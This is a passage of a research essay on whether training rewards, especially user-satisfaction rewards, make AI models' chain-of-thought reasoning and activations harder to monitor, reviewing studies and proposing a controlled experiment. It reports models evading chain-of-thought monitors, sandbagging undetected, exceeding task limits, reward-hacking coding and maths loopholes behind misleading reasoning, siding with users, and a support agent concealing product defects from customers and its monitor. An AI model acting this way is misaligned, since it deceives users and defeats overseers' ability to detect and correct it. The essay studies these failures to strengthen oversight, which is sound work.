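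That second run makes this better causal evidence than anything in OpenAI's record, because the runs differed mainly in whether the reward depended on the reasoning. It is still a single comparison in a small run that wasn't part of any production model. The two companies' results needn't conflict, since the share of the reward that depended on the reasoning could easily have differed. Together they support the claim that a reward that scores reasoning text can make it less revealing if enough of the reward depends on that text. The same would apply to a satisfaction reward if users or raters could see the reasoning and gave lower ratings for whatever they disliked in it.

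### The fall with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and said that it was harder to monitor than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When researchers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors in sabotage tasks. OpenAI saw no evidence of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and inferred that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

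The Stack, quoting the system card, reports that Astra's chains of thought were often shorter than before and more often empty or nearly empty. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained no reasoning text. Those attacks were presumably not trivial, which suggests that the effect is not limited to easy tasks.

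Controllability rose even more sharply. The first two figures in the table come from The Decoder and the other three from Financial Express, both reporting on OpenAI's system cards:

| Model | Length of reasoning | Controllability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10,000 characters | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 10,000 characters | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% |
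| GPT-6 Astra | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 60.9% |

The first two figures aren't comparable with the rest, because 10,000 characters of English is roughly 2,500 tokens and control is harder to maintain over a longer text. The rise among the last three is too large to dismiss, and it isn't unique to OpenAI. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than every model current in October 2026, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test didn't exist yet.

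OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But the number of flags depends on how much misbehaviour the monitors catch, as well as how much occurs. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and monitors caught 80% of the cases, while Astra misbehaved 80 times and monitors caught 50%. Astra would get half as many flags as Sol, 40 against 80, despite misbehaving only 20% less. If the monitors in the simulation relied on the chain of thought, some of the drop in flags could be due to monitors missing more of Astra's misbehaviour.

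Astra's reasoning can still be informative. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether the model would attack simulated targets outside its assignment, the model often acknowledged the limits of the task in its reasoning and then exceeded them.

### Why did the March and November results differ?

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported on two proxies for monitorability: controllability and performance without a chain of thought. The second is relevant because a model that can solve a problem without writing anything down needn't reveal how it did so. Lower perplexity after pretraining improved performance without written reasoning, and so did some changes to the architecture. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. For example, a model that gives each correct token a probability of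 1/8 has a perplexity of 8.

The study found that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase controllability. In an earlier result, from March, reinforcement learning reduced it more than tenfold. Both results can be right, because the study didn't find that reinforcement learning always increases controllability, and the March result came from one open model with 7 billion parameters that was trained only on maths.

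One possible difference is what the training rewards. Maths problems don't come with instructions to reason in lowercase, so rewarding correct answers doesn't encourage a model to keep any ability it had to follow such instructions. Reinforcement learning that also rewards following instructions might improve that ability, and some of the improvement could spread from the answers to the reasoning. In the March scores, models already had far more control over their answers than over their reasoning, so the latter had plenty of room to improve.

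Length could explain part of the March fall as well. Suppose a model obeys an instruction in each sentence with a probability of 0.98, independently of the others. It would then comply throughout 36% of 50-sentence chains but only 1.8% of 200-sentence chains. If training lengthened the reasoning from 50 sentences to 200, controllability would fall twentyfold even though the model was just as likely to obey the instruction in each sentence. The comparison between Astra and Sol holds length roughly fixed, so shorter reasoning can't account for most of Astra's higher score.

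Neither explanation has been tested directly. In any case, the March result no longer supports a general expectation that more reinforcement learning will keep controllability low.

Controllability is also an imperfect guide to monitorability. According to Inc. Russia's report on the November study, models with more control over their reasoning were no more successful at evading monitors in some of the tests. OpenAI accepts that both of its proxy measures are imperfect, but concludes that together they suggest that models' chains of thought become harder to monitor as the models grow more intelligent.

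### Reward, capability or recurrent depth?

OpenAI attributes Astra's fall mainly to capability. The Stack reports that the company is confident architectural changes did not cause it, and that the fall is associated with Astra's ability to do tasks without first putting them into words.

The timing fits the explanation that better pretraining lets a model skip writing out its reasoning. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's published figures as showing little progress in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then steady gains from GPT-5.3 onwards and a huge leap by GPT-6.2. These figures describe base models before any reinforcement learning, so a reward for approval can't have produced the gains. If the explanation is right, the text would have lost evidence of the model's reasoning under any reward.

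Critics of OpenAI suspect that Astra's architecture makes its reasoning harder to monitor. In *Fortune*, Kahn (2026) reported that part of Astra's network uses recurrent depth, or a looped Transformer, which runs the same layers on their own output several times before the model writes the next token. Safety experts told him that this could cause people to lose the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning sooner.

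Their concern follows from Korbak and colleagues' argument that models of the standard design need written text as working memory on hard tasks. For example, a 60-layer network that performs one step per layer couldn't finish a 100-step calculation in one pass, so it would have to write down an intermediate result and continue from there. If the network instead ran 20 of its layers four times each, it would perform 40 + 80 = 120 steps per token and could finish without writing anything down.

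The correlation that OpenAI cites doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Recurrent depth is one way for a model to become more capable without written reasoning, so both sides would expect monitorability to fall as this capability rises. OpenAI's November finding that some architectural changes improve performance without a chain of thought also makes its confidence about Astra harder to accept on trust. The company may have compared versions of the model with and without recurrent depth, which would give it much better evidence than the correlation. On the public evidence, recurrent depth is a plausible contributor to the fall in monitorability, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm it or rule it out.

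The strongest evidence that reward is a cause concerns controllability, which rose almost fourfold from Sol to Astra. The November study links it to reinforcement learning and model-generated data. Astra may therefore have changed for two separate reasons, with pretraining and perhaps architecture reducing its need to write out its reasoning, and later training increasing its control over what it does write. A reduced need to write would make the reasoning less informative even in a model with no tendency to hide anything. Greater control matters mostly when a model has a reason to hide something, as Astra did in the tests that told it to evade its monitors.

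### OpenAI and its critics

OpenAI says it takes the trend seriously and wants to preserve monitorability, but it treats the model's alignment as the main protection and monitoring as a further layer. It stresses that the worrying results come largely from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, and it says auditors need methods beyond the chain of thought. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned against a race into unmonitorability. In 2025, he joined Korbak and others in asking developers to measure and report monitorability.

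In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than the earlier GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. He criticizes the company for reporting the problem without a plan to solve it. He says this result was to be expected and argues that such monitoring has, or soon will have, little value where it matters most. He concedes that monitors that read both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage.

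The two sides now agree that the written reasoning of recent models has become harder to monitor. The pessimistic forecast assumes that developers can't reverse this decline, but there is early evidence that they can. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) report improving three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable.

### What do these results have to do with approval?

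None of these studies varied a satisfaction reward while holding the rest of the training fixed. The March experiment used a verifiable reward, and Google's comparison varied whether the reward applied to the reasoning. The November study concerns reinforcement learning in general. Astra's training differed from Sol's in several ways, so its fall in monitorability can't be attributed to a satisfaction reward or any other single difference.

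Learned rewards played some part in OpenAI's large training runs. In those runs, Guan and colleagues found a few cases where text in a model's final answer fooled their monitors and seemed meant to impress a reward model. But this problem was in the answers, and the reasoning could still have been informative.

OpenAI found similar evidence by asking models follow-up questions, such as whether they had really used the hint. Monitors improved more when they could read the reasoning a model wrote before replying than when they could read only the reply. OpenAI concludes that models are less forthcoming in what they tell the user than in their reasoning. We would expect this if rewards affect answers but not reasoning, although the experiment didn't compare models trained with different rewards.

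The test closest to the grinder example is Scruples, in which a model judges whether the person in a real-life anecdote behaved badly. Researchers present the anecdote as the user's own, or add the user's opinion, and check whether the verdict changes. A monitor has to tell from the output whether the model sided with the user. OpenAI's models were very hard to monitor on this task, even though they did well on most others. Siding with the user, like recommending the grinder, is easy and may need no written reasoning.

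A satisfaction reward that encourages agreement would therefore produce more of the behaviour that monitors are worst at explaining, even if it didn't change the reasoning itself. But there is no sign that reinforcement learning caused this weakness in monitoring. Guan and colleagues name three tests on which o3 became notably less monitorable during training, and Scruples isn't one of them. The clearest evidence linking approval to misleading reasoning is still Williams and colleagues' model, whose reasoning justified its harmful advice.

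## Can legibility be added to the training objective?

Even if a satisfaction reward does nothing to keep a model legible, developers can add a legibility term to the training objective. If that term works without unacceptable drawbacks, they can avoid the trade-off in practice. Researchers have tried several such terms, mostly alongside verifiable rewards. Most of these experiments can therefore show whether training improves legibility, but not whether it still does when the model is also trained for human approval.

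### A reward for reasoning that predicts the answer

Anwar and colleagues reward a model when its chain of thought makes its own answer easier to predict. The reward estimates I(O; Z | X), the information that the reasoning carries about the output, which a monitor needs but which doesn't guarantee that it will succeed. No one has to label answers as good or bad. The calculation has four steps:

1. The model makes 16 attempts at a prompt x, each with a chain of thought zᵢ and an answer oᵢ.
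2. The researchers compute how probable each answer was after its own chain of thought, and how probable it would have been, on average, after all 16.
3. They take the log of the ratio of these probabilities and divide it by the length of the answer, so that long answers have no advantage.
4. They multiply the result by a constant a and cap it at b.

Before the adjustment for length, the estimate is

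Îᵢ = log π(oᵢ|zᵢ, x) − log[(1/16) Σₖ π(oᵢ|zₖ, x)],

and the reward is min(aÎᵢ, b). With a = 20 and b = 0.5, an estimate of 0.01 nats per token earns 0.2, and anything above 0.025 earns 0.5.

Suppose the grinder model's chain of thought favours the cheap grinder in 4 of the 16 attempts. The model recommends the cheap grinder with probability 0.9 after those 4 chains and 0.1 after the other 12, so the average probability is 0.3. Recommending the cheap grinder after reasoning that favours it scores log(0.9/0.3), or 1.10 nats. Recommending it after reasoning that favours the expensive one scores log(0.1/0.3), or −1.10. If all 16 chains contain only general remarks about burrs and motors, the score is zero.

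The reward doesn't require the reasoning to be true, and neither do the tests that Jia and colleagues proposed. A model can therefore score as well by praising build quality as by admitting that it used the hint. The reward also falls to zero when the model is certain of its answer, so a model that has learned from preference training to follow every hint gains almost nothing by mentioning one.

Anwar and colleagues add this reward to the others, so the model still trains on one scalar, with the usual difficulty of choosing weights.

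### Three tasks with loopholes

They tested the reward on tasks where a model could score well by cheating:

- **Coding:** the model sees two tests and earns its reward by passing them. A third, hidden test reveals whether it wrote a general solution or code that works only for the visible tests.
- **Maths:** the checker accepts the right answer to a hard problem, but also any negative number.
- **Formalisation:** the model translates a mathematical statement into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It earns the reward if the result compiles, even if the statement is empty.

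The models had 7 billion parameters, and a monitor of the same size read their reasoning and judged whether they were cheating. In most runs, the model also earned a reward if the monitor found nothing wrong, so hiding any cheating could increase its reward. For comparison, some runs included a further reward, based on ground-truth labels, that was positive when the monitor's verdict was right and negative when it was wrong.

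Anwar and colleagues give the final results in another version of the paper. Each cell below shows the monitor's accuracy, the rate of cheating and the rate of correct solutions, in per cent:

| Reward | Coding | Maths | Formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 92 / 96 / 3 | 32 / 99 / 1 | 16 / 85 / 14 |
| Task + monitor | 28 / 72 / 25 | 6 / 97 / 1 | 1 / 98 / 1 |
| Task + monitor + mutual information | 89 / 12 / 71 | 94 / 1 / 19 | 51 / 26 / 23 |
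| Task + monitor + labels | 94 / 5 / 79 | 94 / 1 / 26 | 81 / 6 / 32 |
| Task without the loophole | 92 / 7 / 78 | 90 / 3 / 24 | 79 / 7 / 34 |

In maths and formalisation, the monitor was usually wrong even when the reward depended only on the task. The models wrote what looked like real attempts at the problem, then gave an answer that used the loophole. They got no reward for satisfying the monitor or a user, so a flawed verifiable reward can be enough to produce reasoning that misleads a monitor.

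The coding rewards show why adding a monitor made things worse. A solution earns 1 for passing the visible tests. The monitor adds 1 if it finds nothing wrong and subtracts 1 if it suspects cheating, so an undetected cheat earns 2, the same as an honest solution that the monitor accepts. Labels marking which solutions cheat add another 1 if the monitor is right and subtract 1 if it is wrong. An accepted honest solution then earns 3, while a cheat earns 1 whether or not the monitor catches it. But a developer with such labels could simply penalise cheating. The mutual-information reward achieved much of the labels' effect without them.

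With this method, the rate of correct solutions was 7 points lower in coding, 5 in maths and 11 in formalisation than with training on a task without the loophole. It was still far higher than with the flawed reward that a developer might actually have. The constants a and b also need careful tuning. In a smaller model, a high cap on the reward led to very simple reasoning and code that often failed even the visible tests.

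### Did the reasoning become more revealing?

The monitor's accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reward also changed how often the models cheated. With the mutual-information reward, a monitor that always answered "not cheating" would have been right about 88% of the time in coding, 99% in maths and 74% in formalisation. The actual monitor was right 89%, 94% and 51% of the time. A measure such as g-mean², which OpenAI uses, would have avoided this problem.

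Some better evidence comes from a model with 3 billion parameters, where adding the mutual-information reward to the coding reward generally reduced the share of cheats that the monitor missed but also produced more false alarms. In the main experiments, the reward clearly reduced cheating, but it is less certain that the remaining cheats were easier to detect.

Anwar and colleagues also used another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, to score the reasoning from 0 to 4 for how easily a person could follow it and from 0 to 4 for how completely it accounted for the answer. Every model scored at least 3.9 for ease of reading, including those that cheated almost every time. Adding the mutual-information reward to the task and monitor rewards raised the completeness score from 1.67 to 2.60 in coding and from 0.97 to 2.47 in formalisation.

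In maths, completeness barely changed, from 3.27 to 3.33. Yet the model that scored 3.27 cheated on 97% of problems, while the monitor was right only 6% of the time. Neither score would have revealed the cheating. The model's reasoning was pleasant to read and seemed thorough, but it gave little indication of what the model was about to do.

The estimate can stop being a useful gauge once a model is trained on it. Under pressure from the monitor, the estimate tracked the monitor's accuracy in coding, with a rank correlation of 0.93. When the model was also trained on the estimate, the correlation fell to 0.35. Anwar and colleagues see this as a success, because the reasoning stayed informative despite the pressure. The drop also means that a developer who trains on the estimate should check the result another way.

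A model might also raise the estimate by copying its answer into its reasoning. The researchers tested this by training GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model, on science questions and telling it about the reward. When told that the grader favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable, the model included at least two copies of the answer in 55% of its chains of thought, up from 4%. When given a detailed explanation of the estimator, it did so in 26%. A judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of cases. Copying adds little reward if the answer is just as predictable from the other 15 chains of thought.

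A more basic weakness of the reward is that it uses the model's own probabilities, so reasoning in a private code would score as well as plain English if the model could use it to reach the answer. In an experiment that deliberately rewarded a small model for misleading its monitor, one of five runs with the mutual-information reward produced text that the monitor couldn't follow. That run had the highest mutual-information estimate, although the model could no longer do the task properly. In another run, the model stopped misleading the monitor altogether, and the other three runs fell between these two. Using a different model's probabilities might remove this weakness, but Anwar and colleagues haven't tested that.

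### Repairing models that had become less monitorable

If ordinary training has already damaged a model's reasoning, developers could repair it in a separate stage. Anwar and colleagues tried this with the objective

maximise E[R_MI] − β · D(π(o|x, z), π₀(o|x, z)).

R_MI is the mutual-information reward, and D measures how far the model's answers have moved from those the starting model would give after the same reasoning. The penalty does not restrict changes to the reasoning itself. The objective does not reward correct answers, approval or satisfying a monitor.

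GPT-OSS-120B was first trained to reason briefly. Its median chain of thought shrank from 886 tokens to 256, and its monitorability score, which combines ease of reading and completeness, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. Its accuracy on science questions hardly changed, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the drop in monitorability.

| Model | Monitorability | Median tokens | Accuracy |
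|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.92 | 886 | 45% |
| Compressed | 0.80 | 256 | 46% |
| Repaired, β = 0.05 | 0.86 | 341 | 47% |
| Repaired, β = 0.01 | 0.90 | 598 | 46% |

The stronger penalty recovered half of the lost monitorability and gave up only 13% of the token savings. The weaker one recovered about five-sixths but gave up 54%. Here, restoring legibility required longer reasoning but did not reduce accuracy, and recovering the first half of the lost monitorability took far fewer extra tokens than recovering the next third.

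Before the next repair, a coding model cheated on 95% of tasks and the monitor was right 7% of the time. Afterwards, the model cheated on 12% and the monitor was right 79% of the time. The size of the drop in cheating is surprising because nothing in the objective discouraged it. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to cheat mainly after misleading reasoning, so once the reward favoured reasoning that matched the code, honest code followed naturally.

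The most dramatic case was a customer-support agent that had learned from documents about company policy to conceal product defects, and from documents about a monitor to keep the concealment out of its reasoning. It denied known defects in 76% of cases. After 200 training steps it disclosed them every time, and the monitor's accuracy rose from 73% to 100%. But once the agent had stopped lying, a monitor that labeled every answer honest would also have scored 100%, so the experiment is better evidence that the training restored honesty than that it restored monitorability.

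A final experiment tried to get a model to write down that it was being tested, which it might know without saying so. With β = 1, Qwen3-32B mentioned this in 28% of its chains of thought, up from 12%. With β = 0.1, the figure fell to 7%. The researchers used probes to check whether the model now recognised tests more often or only mentioned them more often, but they couldn't tell which. We therefore have no confirmation from activations that the reward made the reasoning a fuller account of what the model represents.

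### A bonus for depending on the reasoning

The reward in *Why2Speak* has a similar aim. In this study, a model follows a conversation among several people and decides whether to speak or stay silent. Its reward is

r = 1[correct] × (1 + 0.3 × dep),

where 1[correct] is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. The value of dep is 1 if the model decides differently when its reasoning is cut short, and 0 otherwise. The reward can therefore be 0, 1 or 1.3. This is again one scalar, but because it multiplies the terms, a model can't make up for a wrong decision by relying on its reasoning.

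The bonus had no clear effect on decision quality, which the study measured with macro-F1, a score between 0 and 1 that gives equal weight to speaking and staying silent. The model scored 0.536 before training, 0.520 after training on correct decisions alone, and 0.549 with the bonus. The researchers treat these scores as indistinguishable because repeated runs with the same reward differed by similar amounts.

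Neither reward helped much, partly because GRPO, the training method, updates the model based only on differences in reward between attempts at the same prompt. If every attempt is wrong, they all earn 0 and the model learns nothing. If every attempt is right but only half depend on the reasoning, that half earns 1.3 and the rest earn 1, so the model learns to depend on its reasoning more. The bonus can therefore shape the reasoning on problems the model already solves, but it can't help with those it always gets wrong.

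The study did find that the model performed worse when it produced any reasoning to inspect. The same model scored 0.620 when the researchers trained it to decide immediately, without a chain of thought. This version missed 8% of the moments when it should have spoken, compared with 58% for the untrained model that reasoned first. When the researchers made the version trained to decide immediately write out its reasoning, its score dropped to 0.367.

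The researchers kept probes out of the reward to use them as an independent check. The decision became readable from the activations while the reasoning model was writing, whereas in the model that decided immediately it was readable at the end of the prompt. This suggests that the written reasoning played some part in the decision, but not that the bonus increased its influence. The researchers also warn that cutting reasoning short can switch a model into a different mode, so a changed decision doesn't necessarily mean that the content of the reasoning mattered. Even if the decision does depend on the reasoning, the reasoning may not be faithful.

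### Probes as a training signal

Developers can make activations part of the objective by training on a probe's readings. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, did this with Gemma-3-1B, a small open model. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. A probe on its activations identified the least and most toxic replies, and DPO trained the model to prefer the least toxic one. In a comparison run, a text-only classifier identified them instead.

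They then tested probes that had played no part in training, and new probes fitted to the trained model. The table gives each probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a random toxic reply above a random harmless one:

| Who picked the replies | Toxic replies (23% before) | Probes kept out of training | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
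| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The probes worked better after training on them than after training on the text classifier, although we might have expected training on a probe to ruin it. Wehner and Fritz suggest that to learn a probe's preferences, a model has to keep the features the probe detects.

The classifier's result matters more for satisfaction rewards, because the classifier, like a rater, judged only the text. After training on its preferences, toxicity was harder to read from the activations, even with a new probe. This somewhat supports the claim that rewards on outputs tend to reduce legibility. However, the result is from a single run, and the toxicity rates are based on 100 prompts, so 11% and 14% differ by only three replies. If most of the remaining toxic replies were borderline cases, they would have been harder to detect with any probe.

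Wehner and Fritz got a different result with another training method, in which they fine-tuned the model to imitate toxic comments and added the probe's toxicity score to the loss. The gradient now passed through the probe into the activations, so training could change the activations directly to lower the score. Toxicity rose to 35%, compared with 38% without the penalty. The probes used in training became less accurate, with an AUC of 0.942 to 0.958 instead of 0.974. New probes scored between 0.957 and 0.973, so the activations still contained information about toxicity.

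Both methods use a single objective, and the independent probes confirm that one property stayed readable, but not that the rest of the model's activations did.

### Confessions, checkable solutions and sparse weights

OpenAI's confessions method, from December 2025, keeps the rewards separate instead of adding them. After answering, the model writes a report on whether it followed its instructions. A reward for honesty applies only to this report and doesn't change the reward for the answer. The grinder model could therefore earn its 1.2 for a pleasing recommendation and the full honesty reward for admitting that it had followed the buyer's hint. This resembles Byrnes's proposal to reward communication separately, although here the same network writes both the answer and the report.

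A confession makes a model's self-report more informative, but not its activations or the reasoning behind its answer. OpenAI tested the method in situations designed to expose misbehaviour, where it could compare the confession with what the model had done, and the confessions often reported the misbehaviour. But a confession can't report an influence that the model fails to detect, and a judge deciding whether a confession is honest may face the same difficulty as a rater reading about build quality.

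In 2024, OpenAI studied prover-verifier games to make solutions easier to check. When it trained a model only to give correct answers to school maths problems, people with limited time found the solutions harder to check. Verifiable rewards can therefore make a model's writing less legible too. In the game, a small verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The prover was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, while a "sneaky" version was trained to write wrong solutions that the verifier would accept.

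Each player still had one scalar reward. People became better at checking the honest prover's solutions, and because they had not supplied the reward, their improvement is useful independent confirmation. But a written solution can become easier to check without describing how the network found it.

Weight-sparse transformers, which OpenAI presented in November 2025, make a model's mechanism easier to read. During training, the developers force most weights to zero, so that each unit has only a few connections. They then remove everything a particular task doesn't need and examine the small circuit that remains. The constraint works through the architecture, so it needs no second reward. Testing what can be removed also checks the mechanism more directly than a judge's opinion of the model's reasoning does.

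In OpenAI's experiments, making the weights sparser at a given model size made the circuits easier to understand but the model less capable. This is the most direct evidence for the scarcity premise, that readable mechanisms use up capacity that could otherwise improve performance. Larger models achieved better combinations of capability and interpretability, as expected if extra capacity leaves more room for both. But OpenAI struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than widely used language models have. It also studied circuits for simple tasks and did not test the effects of training on approval.

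### Why a model might still conceal its reasoning

Penalising a model for undesirable reasoning can teach it to hide that reasoning instead of stopping it. The designs differ in how strongly they encourage this.

The mutual-information reward and the bonus in *Why2Speak* don't penalise any particular thought, so by themselves they give a model no reason to leave one out. But developers may combine them with a reward that penalises some thoughts, such as approval from raters who can see the reasoning. The grinder model could then earn both kinds of reward by praising the build quality in its reasoning and giving an answer that follows from it.

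Confessions weaken the incentive to hide the use of a hint, because admitting it doesn't lower the answer's reward as long as the two are rewarded separately. If users read the confession before rating the answer, admitting the hint may again lower the rating. With probes, the risk depends on whether training can change the activations to suit the probe, and on whether developers keep other probes for checking. Sparse weights provide no score for the model to exploit, but a readable circuit could still produce a false explanation.

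Hiding the reasoning from the reward isn't a complete solution either, because pressure on the answers can spread to the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* proposes two countermeasures and reports that they improved monitorability and task performance compared with regular training. The researchers' post about the paper, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, reports that monitorability improved, with comparable or better task performance, in two of the three settings they tried.

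## What experiment would decide between the two views?

A decisive experiment would change the reward and keep everything else the same. Researchers would make copies of one model and train them all on the same shopping conversations, each with a table of grinders and a buyer's stated needs. In half of the conversations, the buyer would also hint at a favourite. There would be four arms, each with a different reward:

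- Satisfaction: a reward model trained on buyers' ratings scores each answer.
- Shuffled: the researchers randomly reassign those scores among the answers to the same prompt, so the scores keep their spread but have no connection with approval.
- Verifiable: a program checks that the recommended grinder meets the stated needs and that every claim matches the table.
- Satisfaction plus legibility: the satisfaction reward plus a weighted legibility term, such as the mutual-information reward that Anwar and colleagues used.

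The prompts have to be the same because training data alone can affect legibility. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small reasoning models on verifiable rewards. In the first 300 steps, monitorability rose by up to 0.17 on the g-mean² scale with instruction-following data, but by only 0.06 with science questions.

The shuffled arm shows what training does when the reward carries no information about approval. Such training can still change the model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that random rewards improved one Qwen model's maths score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, although Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), random rewards can act mainly by changing the entropy of a model's output, and Xiong and colleagues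 attribute gains in monitorability largely to lower entropy. A shuffled reward alone could therefore make reasoning easier to monitor, and researchers who compared the satisfaction arm only with the starting model might attribute that improvement to approval.

### Matching the amount of training

An arm that moves further from the starting model may lose more legibility, whatever its reward. *RL's Razor* (2025) found a similar pattern for forgetting. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot, and the same curve fit both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning.

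The researchers should therefore compare the arms at the same KL divergence, for example at 1, 3, 10 and 30 nats. Bakker and Anwar describe a controller that could keep the arms matched by increasing the weight of the divergence penalty when a model exceeds its target and reducing it when the model is below. Measuring legibility in copies of each model saved at every level would show whether it falls steadily, falls only after heavy optimisation, or recovers.

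Equal KL doesn't guarantee equal change inside the network, so the researchers should also record how far the weights moved and how many updates each arm needed. The shuffled arm may need many more updates, because its reward doesn't push consistently in any direction.

The experiment should also compare models at equal capability, since a more capable model may need less written reasoning. Suppose, at a distance of 10 nats, the verifiable arm solves 70% of a set of test problems and the satisfaction arm solves 64%. If the verifiable arm solved 64% at 6 nats, that earlier copy matches the satisfaction arm's capability better. A difference in legibility that appears both at equal distance and at equal capability would be hard to attribute to either.

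Finally, independent raters have to confirm that satisfaction rose substantially in both arms that reward it, because otherwise the experiment hasn't tested the trade-off.

### What each view predicts

The predictions below concern legibility relative to the starting model. "Holds" means that it does not fall.

| Claim | Satisfaction | Shuffled | Verifiable | Satisfaction plus legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
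| Impossibility | Falls in every run | No prediction | No prediction | Falls in every run |
| Tendency | Falls on average | Falls less | Falls less | May hold, at a cost in satisfaction |
| Conditional | Falls where raters reward something the user did not ask for | Falls less | Falls only if the check is flawed | Falls less, or holds |
| Denial: some training avoids the loss | May fall | No prediction | No prediction | Holds in some runs |
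| Denial: approval is not the cause | Falls no more than with shuffled scores | Falls as much as with satisfaction | Falls at least as much as with satisfaction | Holds |
| Denial: approval helps | Holds, or falls least of the first three | Falls more | Falls more | Holds |

Suppose the starting model names the buyer's hint in 60% of the cases where the hint changed its recommendation, and that after training the rate is 55% with the satisfaction reward, 59% with shuffled scores, 59% with the verifiable reward and 60% with the legibility term. These results would support the tendency claim. If satisfaction had also risen substantially in the arm with the legibility term, they would refute the impossibility claim, at least for faithful reports. If the rate had also fallen to 55% with the verifiable reward, the loss would look like an effect of informative rewards in general.

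To test the conditional claim, researchers would compare conversations with and without a hint. They should also vary whether the prompt includes instructions for handling the hint, because Yan and Hewitt found that a reward can reduce monitorability without openly contradicting the prompt. When they removed a word limit from the prompt but still rewarded answers that exceeded it, monitorability averaged 0.19, compared with 0.21 when the prompt included the limit.

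### Old probes and new ones

The results for activations will depend on when the researchers fit their tools. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) followed an open model through reinforcement learning on code and tested whether a probe could decode which item the prompt had paired with a given name. The accuracy of a probe fitted before this training fell from 0.864 to 0.714. With new probes fitted to each later copy of the model, accuracy fell only to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. The result comes from a single training run, and elsewhere the paper reports no detected trend for refitted probes.

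The experiment should report results for both the old probe and the new one. The first shows how well an overseer's existing monitor works after the model is updated, and the second shows what the overseer could still learn by training a new monitor.

Researchers also have to choose which tokens to probe. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions at judging whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and post-training made the answers worse on average. In two models, Laubrock swapped middle-layer activations between the base and fine-tuned versions. This transferred the whole difference between the versions when done at the tokens of the question that followed the text, but had no effect at the tokens of the text itself. In the grinder experiment,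 a probe on the buyer's message alone might therefore show no change even if training had altered how the model used the hint.

### Scores that look good on random networks

A common way to score a sparse autoencoder is to have a language model explain each feature, then test how well the explanation identifies the words that activate the feature. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to copies with random weights. In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones.

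If all four arms scored 0.80 on such a test, we couldn't conclude that training had preserved legibility, because a randomised copy of each network might score almost as well. The researchers should score those copies too. If the copies scored 0.78, the test would be nearly useless for this purpose. The researchers could also count how many different words activate each feature, which did separate trained from random networks in Heap and colleagues' study. Features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words, while those of random networks tended to respond to one or a few.

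### Probes that detect something else

A flexible probe can learn almost any labels, including meaningless ones. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Researchers train a second probe on random labels and compute

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe that detects the hint with 90% accuracy and learns random labels with 60% accuracy has a selectivity of 30 points. If another arm's probe scores 93% and 85%, its selectivity is only 8 points, so its higher accuracy is weaker evidence that the model's internals are legible.

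A probe can be highly selective while detecting only a correlate of the property, because random labels are unrelated to both. If buyers who hint at the expensive grinder also write longer messages, for example, the probe could be detecting length. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to mean that the activations encode the property. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), probes gave positive results for a concept absent from the activations whenever a correlated feature was present. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on such features.

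The researchers should test each probe on conversations in which the hint and its likely correlates vary independently. They should then swap activations, as in circuit analysis, to check that the model uses the information the probe detects.

A successful probe also doesn't prove that the model's output hides anything. Ravulapalli and Chadha give the example of a model that scores option A at 0 and option B at −2 or −1, depending on which option is correct. The model always chooses A, but its score for B reveals the correct answer, so a probe that finds that answer hasn't uncovered hidden knowledge. A fair test would compare the probe with a classifier given only the model's output scores.

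### Intervening on the supposed cause

To test whether reports are faithful, the researchers would run the same conversation many times with and without the hint. They could also edit the reasoning to see whether the answer changes with it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) treats this effect of the reasoning on the answer as one dimension of faithfulness.

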